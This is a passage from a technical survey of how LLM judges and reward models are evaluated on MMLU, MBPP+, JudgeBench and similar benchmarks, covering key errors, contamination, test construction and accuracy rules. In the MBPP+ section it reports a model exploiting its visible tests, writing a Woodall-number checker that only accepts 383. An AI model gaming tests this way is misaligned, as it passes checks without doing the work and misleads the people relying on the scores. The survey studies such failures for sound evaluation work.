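MMLU, like MATH500, is saturated. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later the leading models still scored 86% or 87%, with GPT-4o at 87.4%. By February 2025, the best scores had passed 90%, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes the benchmark as too easy for state-of-the-art models. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o led in 2024 with 72.6%, but it is far behind the leading models of 2026.

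Errors in the key put a rough upper limit on the score a model can get without having learned the key. A model with perfect knowledge of MMLU's subjects, but not trained on the key, would lose the 1.42% of questions where the key has the wrong letter, about three-quarters of those with no right option, and half of those with two right options. It would score about 97%, or about 95% if it also had to guess at random on every unclear question. A model that scored well above this range would probably have learned some of the key's mistakes.

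Contamination is harder to define for MMLU than for MATH500. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure what a model has learned from its training data, so having read a virology textbook doesn't count as contamination. Contamination occurs when the training data includes a test question together with its keyed letter. The questions came from public websites, so this could have happened even before the benchmark existed.

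Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on MMLU's faulty questions than on its sound ones, as they should. In professional law and formal logic, however, the models did about as well on the faulty questions, or even better. They suggest that the models may have memorised these questions.

This is much weaker evidence than a model reciting the second half of a MATH500 problem. It comes from only 18 faulty questions in law and 13 in logic. In 11 of the law questions and 9 of the logic questions, the fault was that more than one option was right, and a model that picks one of two right options will match the key about half the time without having memorised anything. Memorisation is still a reasonable worry with public questions this old, for judges as well as solvers.

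### What a judge has to know

One of MMLU's medical questions describes a man whose blood calcium falls after surgeons remove his thyroid and tie off several vessels in his neck. The task is to identify which damaged vessel is responsible. The right answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery at the base of the neck, because that branch is the main blood supply to the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium. Suppose one response gives this explanation, and another gives the same account of the glands but attributes their blood supply to a branch of the external carotid artery. Both explanations are coherent, and they differ in a single anatomical fact. A judge can decide at once if it has learned that fact, but otherwise it won't find the mistake however many times it rereads the responses.

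A judge that can't solve a MATH500 problem may still detect that a line of algebra doesn't follow from the one before. Some MMLU questions allow the same kind of check, in subjects such as formal logic and college mathematics, but Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as mostly knowledge-driven.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. Of their eleven main judges, ten had lower judge accuracy on MMLU than on MATH500. The best judge on MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 79.8%, while the best on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 92.4%. Contamination may have inflated the Qwen models' figures on MATH500, but the Llama and Gemma judges mostly show the same pattern. Gemma-2-27B, for example, scored 71.4% on MATH500 and 52.7% on MMLU. The two benchmarks produce different pairs, which may not be equally difficult, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to missing knowledge.

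Better evidence comes from having the judges reason before giving a verdict. This made them less likely to choose their own wrong responses on both benchmarks, but the relative improvement was smaller on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 59.5% to 27.0% on MATH500 but only from 68.4% to 63.3% on MMLU. Extra reasoning can help a judge find a mistake in a derivation, but it cannot supply a fact the judge never learned.

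## MBPP+: marking a program by running it

A checker for code runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the outputs. It can't compare the program with a reference text the way it compares mathematical answers, because two correct programs for the same task may share hardly a line. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) found little correlation between how closely a model's programs resembled the reference and how often they worked.

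MBPP+ extends MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark introduced by Austin and colleagues at Google. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a description (usually one sentence), a reference solution and three tests. Each test pairs an input with the output that the program must return. The median reference solution is five lines long. In a random sample of 100 tasks, 58 were mathematical, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, and 43 involved processing lists.

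The prompt normally includes the tests because the description rarely gives the function's name or the form of its inputs.

### A wrong program that passes

Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. It has these tests:

| String | Character | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| hello | l | heo |
| abcda | a | bcd |
| PHP | P | H |

A model might respond with this function:

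```python
def remove_Occ(text, char):
    return text.replace(char, "")
```

This function deletes every occurrence of the character, but the task is to delete only the first and last. It still passes because the character appears exactly twice in each test. Every program that Austin and colleagues' best model wrote for this task made the same mistake. They exposed it with a harder test, the string "hellolloll", for which a correct function returns "helollol" and the one above returns "heoo".

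A correct function needs only one more line:

```python
def remove_Occ(text, char):
    text = text.replace(char, "", 1)
    return text[::-1].replace(char, "", 1)[::-1]
```

The first line of the body removes the leftmost occurrence. The second reverses the string, removes one more and reverses it back.

To see how common such mistakes were, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. Their model had solved 33 of the 50 by the original tests but only 29 by the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were false. Occasionally the model exploited the tests in its prompt. One task was to write a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, 895 and so on). The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a function that checks whether the input is 383.

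### How EvalPlus adds tests

Writing harder tests by hand is slow. Liu, Xia and colleagues automated most of the work with a system called EvalPlus, which they described in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They first applied EvalPlus to HumanEval, a similar benchmark of 164 Python tasks, and MBPP+ came later.

The method needs a reference solution that works, so people first check the tasks and repair or rewrite faulty solutions. ChatGPT then uses the reference solution and some existing tests to generate new inputs that might expose mistakes, about 30 per task for HumanEval. Next, a program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number, removing an item from a list or repeating part of a string. It keeps changing the results in the same way, and for HumanEval it produced up to 1,000 more inputs per task. Some tasks also have a contract, a condition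 such as n > 0 that an input must meet, which filters out inputs the task was never meant to cover.

Finally, the checker runs the reference solution and the model's program on every input. If the outputs differ on any input, it marks the model's program wrong. Using so many tests is practical because the reference solution produces the required outputs, so nobody has to write them.

One small change to an input would expose the mistake on Task 11. Repeating the "l" in "hello" gives "helllo", for which a correct reference solution returns "helo" and the faulty function returns "heo". The Woodall task shows why ChatGPT's suggestions are needed too. Adding or subtracting 1 from 383 gives 384 or 382, and the faulty function correctly rejects both. It fails only when an input is another Woodall number. Small random changes take a long time to reach one, but a model that understands the task can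 suggest 7 straight away.

The number of tests is a poor guide to how strict they are. HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per task, but Liu and colleagues found that about 16 well-chosen tests per task were nearly as strict. GPT-4 passed 88.4% of tasks with HumanEval's original tests, 78.0% with the smaller selection and 76.2% with the full HumanEval+ set.

### From MBPP to MBPP+

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes, describes how the maintainers built MBPP+. They started with about 427 tasks that Austin and colleagues had checked and edited by hand, and dropped the ill-formed ones, which left 399. They also corrected faulty reference solutions and raised the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5.

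Some of the remaining tasks were broken. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives an example from MBPP in which the function has to report whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty. One original test requires the answer True for a list whose first member is not empty, so every correct program fails, while a wrong program passes all the tests. In April 2024 the maintainers of EvalPlus removed 21 tasks because their original tests were wrong, which left 378 tasks. The maintainers told users to expect pass rates about four percentage points higher.

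Chen and colleagues' results fit the 378-task version of MBPP+. For example, they report that Qwen2.5-14B preferred its own program to GPT-4o's on 2.1% of tasks. That is 8 tasks out of 378, whereas no whole number of tasks out of 399 rounds to 2.1%.

### Pass@1

The usual score on MBPP+ is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's program passes every test when it gets one attempt. If the model writes several programs per task, pass@1 is the average share of them that pass. The general form, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass, the estimate for that task is

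1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%.

Scores based on different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable. In one of Austin and colleagues' experiments, their largest model solved 58.4% of tasks at least once in 80 attempts, but only 16.8% of its individual programs passed. Chen and colleagues had each model write one program per task, so pass@1 is the share of tasks the model solved.

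The added tests lowered pass@1 considerably. The first two columns of figures below come from EvalPlus leaderboard data for models available in late 2023 and are consistent with the 399-task version. The last column is calculated from those two.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests | Share of failures that only the added tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83.5% | 70.7% | 44% |
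| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.5% | 69.7% | 42% |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 73.2% | 59.9% | 33% |
| Gemini Pro | 72.9% | 57.9% | 36% |

Between 15% and 21% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. If a researcher built differing pairs using only the original tests, a fair number of the programs marked right would be wrong.

### Where the marks still go wrong

Vague descriptions are one source of error. One of the original MBPP tasks asks for the number of squares in a rectangle without further explanation. Even Task 11 is unclear when the character appears only once. The first occurrence is then also the last, so it seems natural to remove it, but a programmer could reasonably leave the string unchanged because there is no pair to remove. The description and the three tests don't specify which behavior is correct, so an added test of this case would mark one reasonable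 program wrong.

Models score much higher when the tasks are clearer. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 63 of 100 tasks in their original form and 79 after hand editing, which had changed the description or tests of 71. *MHPP* (2024) attributes 18.8% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to the tasks themselves, 10.6% to unclear descriptions and 8.2% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. The share should be lower on MBPP+, which leaves out many of the worst tasks. In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues rewrote MBPP's descriptions to remove ambiguity and evaluated each program against several sets of tests instead of one.

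A faulty reference solution does more harm, because it supplies the required output for every added test. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date was valid, lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999. The original tests never exposed the fault. If this solution had supplied the outputs for new tests, correct programs would have failed. The EvalPlus maintainers corrected three more reference solutions in MBPP+ in June 2024, two months after cutting the benchmark to 378 tasks. Two studies that report results on 378 tasks may therefore have used slightly different answer keys.

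Marks also depend on time limits, because EvalPlus counts a program that runs out of time as a failure. By default, the limit is one second or four times the running time of the reference solution, whichever is longer. A correct but slow program can pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one, and the maintainers have raised the minimum from an initial 0.05 seconds partly for this reason. EvalScope, another tool for running benchmarks, allows 20 seconds per problem. The Python version also matters. According to the EvalPlus release notes, some correct programs failed because they used syntax too new for the installed version.

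Some wrong programs still pass, because no finite set of tests covers every input. The MATH500 checker's errors are almost always right answers marked wrong, but MBPP+ can both fail correct programs and pass wrong ones, so either program in a differing pair can have the wrong mark. There are no published rates for either kind of error on the 378 tasks. The tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or well designed.

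### What the judge cannot see

On MATH500 or MMLU, a sufficiently skilled judge can work out the correct mark by solving the problem and comparing its answer with the two responses. On MBPP+, the mark depends on how a program behaves on about a hundred inputs, and the judge normally cannot see those inputs or run the program.

Chen and colleagues told their judges to consider "whether the functions successfully pass the provided test cases". The provided tests are very unlikely to include the added ones, because the average prompt in EvalScope's version of MBPP+ is only 376 characters long, too short for a hundred tests. A judge presumably sees the original three or so.

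If the wrong program fails a test the judge can see, the judge can find the fault by working through the code with that input. But if it fails only an added test, both programs pass all the visible ones. A judge that followed the instruction literally would then call a tie, which scores zero. To pick the right program, it has to think of an input that separates them, such as a string with three l's in Task 11. In the 2023 leaderboard data, between a third and just under half of the failures were on added tests only, and the share was larger for the two OpenAI models, which had the highest scores. The proportion in Chen and colleagues' pairs may differ, since they used other models and a cleaner set of tasks.

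Wrong programs also tend to look correct. For Austin and colleagues' largest model, more than 63% of failures were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong output. In an example from Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT had to return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its program found and sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set in the last line. Python sets don't preserve order, so the sorting was wasted, but the program passed all the original tests. To catch the error, a judge has to notice the conversion and know its effect.

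Working through code in this way takes several steps. In 2021, Austin and colleagues found that even their largest models generally could not predict a program's output for a given input. Models have improved greatly since then, but the judges in Chen and colleagues' main experiments had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out the steps. This may be part of why all eleven were less accurate on MBPP+ than on MATH500. When the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B reason in writing first, it chose its own wrong program over a right one in 21.1% of cases, down from 65.4%.

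Judging one program at a time is difficult too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. GPT-4-Turbo did best but still made frequent mistakes. Being able to run the code would make the task easier, but the judge would still have to choose inputs that reveal the fault.

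### Current scores and harder benchmarks

LLM Reference's *MBPP+*, a page that collects published results, listed a top score of 83.1% in November 2026. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was second with 81.5%. The page lists mostly small or open models and leaves out the flagship models of the leading American laboratories, so 83.1% is probably not the best current models can do.

Still, scores have risen surprisingly little. GPT-4-Turbo scored 70.7% in 2023, which would be about 75% with the broken tasks removed, only eight points below the 2026 leader. PrismML's 1-bit 27B, a model compressed to save memory, scored 79.6%. When such different models score so close together, many of the remaining failures are probably due to vague descriptions or faulty reference solutions. Strong models will then produce few differing pairs, as on MATH500, and more of the marks on those pairs will be doubtful.

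Contamination is also a concern. In 2021, Austin and colleagues found little overlap with their own models' training data. A single training document contained more than half the lines of the reference solution for only 32 of the 974 tasks. But they had allowed the crowdworkers to use internet sources, and the benchmark has been public ever since. *MHPP* calls contamination a significant problem, and Uniyal and colleagues report that the exact wording of the tasks appears in training data. EvalPlus leaves avoiding contamination to model providers. As on the other two benchmarks, memorised solutions could help a judge as well as a solver.

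Researchers still use MBPP+ to test models that write code. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of model training, reports results on its 378 tasks. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) is a much larger and harder set for testing judges. It has 5,352 pairs of responses and covers writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests, which check individual parts of a program. As with MBPP+, the judge must decide which response is correct without running anything. On the pairs that involve writing code, every judge tested was substantially less accurate than on earlier benchmarks of paired programs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which reviews this work, counts 26 judges in the CodeJudgeBench comparison and concludes that judges' decisions about code are sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt design.

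## Turning marked responses into test pairs

A checker marks one response at a time, but a judge usually chooses between two, so researchers have to pair the marked responses. A careless pairing can let a judge pick the correct response without checking the work.

Many pairs can't be used to measure a judge's accuracy. If two responses to the question about pens both end in £8, a judge may prefer the clearer one, and the answer key gives no grounds for calling that a mistake. If the responses end in £8.04 and £9, the first is closer, but the key doesn't rank wrong answers. The key can be used to check the judge's choice only in a differing pair, where the checker has marked exactly one response right. Chen and colleagues calculate judge accuracy from these pairs alone.

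In everyday use, a judge will often be given two right responses or two wrong ones, and this test excludes such pairs. Its accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong response doesn't show whether it would notice that both responses are wrong.

### The judge against other models

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure self-preference, so each of their pairs contains one response from the judge itself and one from an opponent model. The eleven main judges are five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, four Llama models with 3 to 70 billion, and two Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion. The seven opponents are Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3.5, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

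Every model answered each question once, and the researchers paired each judge's response with each opponent's. The 500 problems from MATH500, 1,000 from MMLU and 378 from MBPP+ gave 13,146 pairs per judge and about 145,000 in total, including the differing pairs.

All the judges have the same seven opponents. Earlier studies of self-preference often tested only a few combinations or gave each judge different opponents, which made judges hard to compare. The pairs still differ between judges because one response in each pair is the judge's own.

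This lets a strong judge score well by always choosing its own response, without reading either one. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest judge accuracy on MATH500, reaching 98.0% against Llama-3.2-1B. But in every differing pair where the smaller model was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong response. Those pairs were therefore no more than about 2% of the total, and always choosing its own response would have scored at least 98%. Qwen2.5-72B also chose its own response every time it was wrong and Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemma-2-2B was right. It chose a correct response over its own wrong one only in pairs with GPT-4o or Mistral-Small.

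The prompt doesn't name the authors, but a judge can behave like this without recognising its own writing. If it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering, it will prefer the response that contains the mistake.

Tan and colleagues also object to pairing responses from different models because a weak model's errors may be too easy to spot and each model has its own style. If GPT-4o puts key steps in bold and a weaker opponent doesn't, a judge that favors bold text will usually pick the right response because of its formatting. When Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write long working notes before responding, they guarded against one such difference by showing the judge only the final response.

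### One model answering many times

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of responses by the same model, to avoid differences between models. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right response with a wrong one. They expected these pairs to be difficult to judge, because a model that cannot answer a question consistently should also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

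The result was 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, and the rest come from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, whose makers try to limit contamination.

The researchers also checked the marks a second time. For MMLU-Pro, they told GPT-4o to end each response by writing its chosen letter five times. One response identified the correct jaw muscle, option I, but ended in "IIIIi", so the program found no valid answer. Without a second check, this correct response could have been used as the incorrect one in a pair. GPT-4o-mini therefore compared each response with the correct answer, ignoring format, and the researchers discarded any response on which it disagreed with the program. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's 7,000 MMLU-Pro responses, so this removed about 160.

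Taking both responses from one model also made their lengths similar. Across JudgeBench, right responses average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561. These averages could still hide a difference within one of the four kinds of question, such as coding, which makes up only 12% of the pairs.

### Pairs that are harder for their author

A set built from one model's mistakes is likely to be unusually hard for that model. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs built from GPT-4o's responses and 44.8% on the pairs built from its own.

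Some of that drop occurred because Claude's pairs were harder for everyone. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so it did slightly worse even after escaping its own mistakes. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let d be the extra difficulty of Claude's pairs for any judge, and h the penalty for judging one's own pairs, and assume that h is the same for both models. Then

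d + h = 64.3 − 44.8 = 19.5 for Claude, and

d − h = 56.6 − 53.9 = 2.7 for GPT-4o,

which gives d = 11.1 and h = 8.4. On these assumptions, judging its own pairs cost Claude about eight points, less than half of the drop. The extra difficulty partly reflects a different mix of questions, since knowledge pairs make up 57% of Claude's set and 44% of GPT-4o's.

An eight-point penalty is still enough to change a ranking. It applies only to the model that wrote the pairs, so a set like JudgeBench is fairer for comparing other judges with each other than with GPT-4o.

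### Removing lucky and unlucky responses

JudgeBench needs only one right response among several, and that one could be right by chance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), draws on MMLU-Pro, MATH, MBPP+, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each gave 32 responses to each of up to 500 prompts per benchmark.

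The researchers normally kept a prompt only if between 10% and 90% of a model's responses to it were right, which meant 4 to 28 out of 32. They kept up to 128 prompts from each model per benchmark and drew five differing pairs of responses from each prompt, for up to 2,560 pairs per benchmark. Both responses in a pair came from the same model.

One purpose of the lower limit is to exclude questions on which a model guessed the letter and made up the reasoning, but it excludes only some of them. A model that picks at random among ten options each time will be right about 3.2 times in 32 on average, and it has a 40% chance of being right at least four times, which is enough for the question to pass the filter. On GPQA, which has four options, the chance is about 97%.

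The lower limit also protects against errors in the key. Suppose the key for a question lists C, the true answer is B, and a capable model answers B four times out of five and C once. The checker marks the four correct responses wrong and the incorrect one right, so a judge scores only by preferring the incorrect response. Without a lower limit, repeated sampling will pick up such a question if the model gives the key's wrong answer even once. This may help explain why Land and Bikel flagged 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs as probably mislabelled. In PPE, the model would have to give that wrong answer at least four times in 32 before the question could enter the set.

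### When the shorter program is usually right

PPE shows that length can reveal which response is correct even when both come from one model. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently picks the longer response, since it agreed with human voters only 6.1% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best judge or reward model on each benchmark. The third column is based on the assumption that the two responses are rarely the same length, so that picking the shorter one succeeds whenever picking the longer one fails.

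| Benchmark | Always pick the longer | Always pick the shorter (calculated) | Best judge or reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| MATH | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| MBPP+ | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| IFEval | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

On four of the benchmarks, response length barely helps predict which response is correct. On MBPP+, however, always picking the shorter response would score about 0.69. Of the fifteen judges and reward models compared, only the reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini each scored 0.54 at best.

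The cause may be how Frick and colleagues obtained the programs. Some models kept writing nearly identical code, so the researchers told them to add comments explaining each part. If a model comments more when it is unsure, its longer responses will more often be wrong, but this is only a conjecture. The length cue also seems to come largely from one model. On a related measure, a score of 0.5 means that length carries no information. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku's responses scored 0.43, and those of the other three models scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

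Whatever the cause, the MBPP+ figures are hard to interpret. A judge that reads code fairly well but prefers thorough comments could score near 0.5, and one that can't read code at all could reach 0.69 by favouring shorter responses. JudgeBench's matched averages don't rule out a similar problem among its 42 coding pairs. A simple precaution is to select pairs for each benchmark so that the longer response is right in half of them. Failing that, a length baseline like PPE's at least exposes the problem.

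### A human solution against a model's error

The mathematics part of RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models, pairs a correct solution written by a person with a model's failed attempt. This takes less work because benchmarks such as MATH already come with worked solutions, so researchers need to collect only the wrong responses.

People and language models write solutions differently. A textbook solution to the problem about Tom's marbles might take two sentences, while a language model is likely to restate the question, number its steps and box the result. If the human-written solution is the correct one in every pair, a judge can get full marks by preferring terse prose, and a judge that prefers the usual chatbot style may do worse than chance.

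RewardBench is also close to saturated. Tan and colleagues report that the best reward model scored 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, while leading reward models scored at most 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect contamination, because the mathematics pairs draw on data from Lightman and colleagues that developers now widely use to train reward models. Differences in style could also have contributed, and JudgeBench's questions are harder, so the gap doesn't show how much each cause matters.

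Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, responded to this saturation by building new sets from harder questions. One set takes 116 problems that GPT-4o could not solve from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and pairs each reference solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. Another uses 310 competition problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. The researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to these until they had a failing one for every problem.

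These questions are harder, but the pairs share RewardBench's weakness because the right response always comes from the benchmark and the wrong one from a GPT model. Selecting questions that a strong model fails also raises the share with faulty keys. When GPT-4o gets a grade-school problem "wrong", it is reasonable to suspect the key, and Findeis and colleagues examined the validity of the GSM8K questions they used.

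For long factual answers, the same researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two responses to each prompt, then inserted false statements into one. Both responses therefore came from the same model and had much the same style. When they didn't call a tie, three human annotators agreed with the intended verdict 76.8% of the time on average, so the errors were far from obvious. Frick and colleagues object to altered responses in general because artificial errors may not resemble the ones models make. A judge could learn to notice a false date in an otherwise sound paragraph and still miss a mistaken assumption that runs through a whole derivation.

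### One right solution among ten

RewardMATH, which builds on MATH500, compares one right solution with nine wrong ones, so a reward model is less likely to succeed by chance. A model that scores solutions at random will rank the right one first 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair.

Comparing the right solution with nine wrong ones is also harder for a competent judge. If each comparison were independent, a judge that is right on 95% of single pairs would prefer the right solution in all nine with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. At 69%, the accuracy of the length rule on MBPP+, the probability falls to under 4%. Real comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same right solution. If that solution is unusually short, a rule that favours short solutions may choose it in all nine comparisons. Even so, a weak cue is much less useful against nine alternatives than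 against one.

If the right solution were in a textbook style and all nine wrong ones came from chatbots, a judge could tell them apart by style alone. Adding wrong solutions helps only if they vary in length and style and some of them resemble the right one. Nine distinct errors are also hard to collect for an easy problem without using weak models, whose mistakes may be obvious.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) released AceMath-RewardBench, a test for mathematical reward models, in *AceMath*. It draws on several datasets of varying difficulty and aims to give robust results when the style of the responses changes.

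### Too few mistakes to judge

All of these methods need wrong responses, and strong models produce few on the older benchmarks. Suppose two models make 10 and 15 errors on the 500 problems of MATH500, and 8 of the problems defeat both. The first model then fails alone on 2 problems and the second fails alone on 7, which leaves 9 differing pairs. In general, two models with e₁ and e₂ errors, of which s fall on the same problems, produce

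e₁ + e₂ − 2s

differing pairs. Two weaker models with 200 and 250 errors, 100 of them shared, would produce 250.

Nine pairs are far too few to test a judge. A judge that guessed at random would get at least seven of them right 9% of the time. With so few pairs, checker errors are also a serious problem. If the checker wrongly rejected 1% of right responses, well below the usual rate for rule-based checkers on MATH, about five of each model's right responses would be marked wrong. As many as seven of the nine pairs could then contain two right responses.

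Matching a strong judge with a weak opponent also yields few pairs in which the judge's response is wrong and the opponent's is right. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong response over a right one from Llama-3.2-1B in 16.7% of such pairs when it gave its verdict immediately, and in 33.3% when it reasoned first. There were probably only six such pairs, and the judge chose its own response in one when it answered immediately and in two when it reasoned first. Chen and colleagues' averages over seven opponents are steadier, but some of the figures they average come from only a handful of problems.

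Repeated sampling helps because a model that is usually right will eventually make a mistake. If it answers a question correctly 98% of the time, the probability of at least one error is about 10% in five attempts and 48% in 32. But PPE's upper limit would remove nearly all of these questions, because it requires at least four of the 32 attempts to be wrong, and the chance of that is under 0.4%. The limit removes questions that are too easy, but it also removes most of the pairs that a strong model could supply.

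Even without such a limit, better models yield fewer usable questions. Out of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o gave both right and wrong responses to 347 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to only 233. Still, a few hundred pairs can be enough to rank judges. When Tan and colleagues expanded their knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770, the six judges they tested stayed in the same order, although individual scores moved by up to about four points.

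The more lasting solution is to use harder questions, as CodeJudgeBench does for programming.

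## Turning verdicts into an accuracy figure

A judge's choice between two responses can depend on which comes first in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. This can distort the simplest accuracy figure, which is how often the judge picks the response that the checker marked right when shown each differing pair once. A judge that always picked the first response would score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the right one came first.

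When the responses are in random order, a judge that always picks the first one scores about 50%, but random order still overstates the accuracy of a judge with some skill. Suppose a judge identifies the right response in 60% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the rest. It gets half of the remaining 40% right by chance and scores 80%. Showing it every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, reveals these guesses, because on those pairs it picks a different response each time.

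### Combining the two verdicts

Chen and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both show each pair in both orders, and combine the verdicts in the same way. Call the responses a and b. A verdict counts +1 if it favours a, −1 if it favours b, and 0 if it is a tie, wherever the two responses appeared in the prompt. If v₁ and v₂ are the verdicts in the two orders, the combined verdict is

a if v₁ + v₂ > 0, b if v₁ + v₂ < 0, and a tie if v₁ + v₂ = 0.

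Judge accuracy is then the share of differing pairs on which the combined verdict is the right response.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Combined verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right response, right response | right response | 1 |
| right response, tie | right response | 1 |
| right response, wrong response | tie | 0 |
| tie, tie | tie | 0 |
| wrong response, tie | wrong response | 0 |
| wrong response, wrong response | wrong response | 0 |

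In the question about the price of twelve pens, one response ends in £8 and the other in £8.04. If the judge answers "first better" in both orders, it has chosen each response once, so the combined verdict is a tie and the judge scores zero. Tan and colleagues justify this by arguing that an inconsistent judge is either guessing or unable to tell the responses apart reliably.

The rule gives full credit to a judge that picks the right response in one order and calls a tie in the other. A stricter rule would require the right response both times. A softer one would average the two orders and give half a point for an inconsistent pair, which would put the judge in the earlier example back at 80%. All three rules are valid, but they produce different accuracy figures from the same verdicts.

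### What a guesser would score

The rule also determines how well a judge could do without any ability to tell right from wrong.

| How the judge chooses | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always the first response | 0% |
| A fresh coin flip in each order | 25% |
| At random among first, second and tie in each order | 33% |
| The same response in both orders, for reasons unrelated to correctness | 50% |

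The coin-flipping judge has to pick the right response twice, which happens a quarter of the time. With three equally likely verdicts there are nine combinations, and three of them score a point: right twice, right then tie, and tie then right. The last row describes a judge that is perfectly consistent but can't tell which response is correct, such as one that always prefers the response with more bold text, on pairs where bold text doesn't predict correctness.

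So there is no single chance level. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "just slightly better than random guessing" on JudgeBench, where it scored 56.6% on the main set. That description is fair if GPT-4o's mistakes come from consistent but irrelevant preferences. If it was mostly inconsistent on the pairs it missed, the better comparison is with coin flips, and 56.6% is more than twice their expected score.

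Reporting how many of the other pairs a judge gets wrong and how many it judges inconsistently would distinguish between judges with the same accuracy. A judge that is right on 56% of pairs, wrong on 10% and inconsistent on 34% is right on about 85% of the pairs it judges consistently. Another judge could be right on 56% and wrong on 44%. Both have an accuracy of 56%, but the first could be very useful to someone who can send the inconsistent pairs to a person.

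### Reward models have a different chance level

A reward model scores each response separately, so there is no order to swap, and random scores would be right on 50% of pairs.

This makes reward models look better than judges of the same ability. Suppose a judge and a reward model each recognise the right response in half of the pairs and guess on the rest. The reward model scores 75%. The judge scores 62.5% if it guesses at random in each order, and 50% if it always guesses the first response.

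Tan and colleagues tested reward models separately from judges, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The leading reward models scored at most 64% on JudgeBench, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge. If a reward model identifies a share s of the right responses and guesses on the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/2, so 64% corresponds to s = 28%. If a judge flips a coin each time it guesses, its score is s + (1 − s)/4, so 64.3% corresponds to s = 52%. If it picks the first response instead, s is 64.3%. Claude's score would mean roughly the same as the reward model's only if its guesses were the same in both orders.

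Marked responses can also be used to calculate a reward model's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If researchers calculate it over many questions at once, it is a stricter measure than judge accuracy because it also compares responses to different questions. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to the right response and 0.8 to the wrong one on an easy question, and 0.4 and 0.3 on a hard question. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the right response to the hard question scores lower than the wrong response to the easy one. Only three of the four possible comparisons between a right and a wrong response are therefore correct, and the area is 0.75. This matters if a developer wants to accept every response above a fixed score, but not if the reward model only compares answers to the same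 question.

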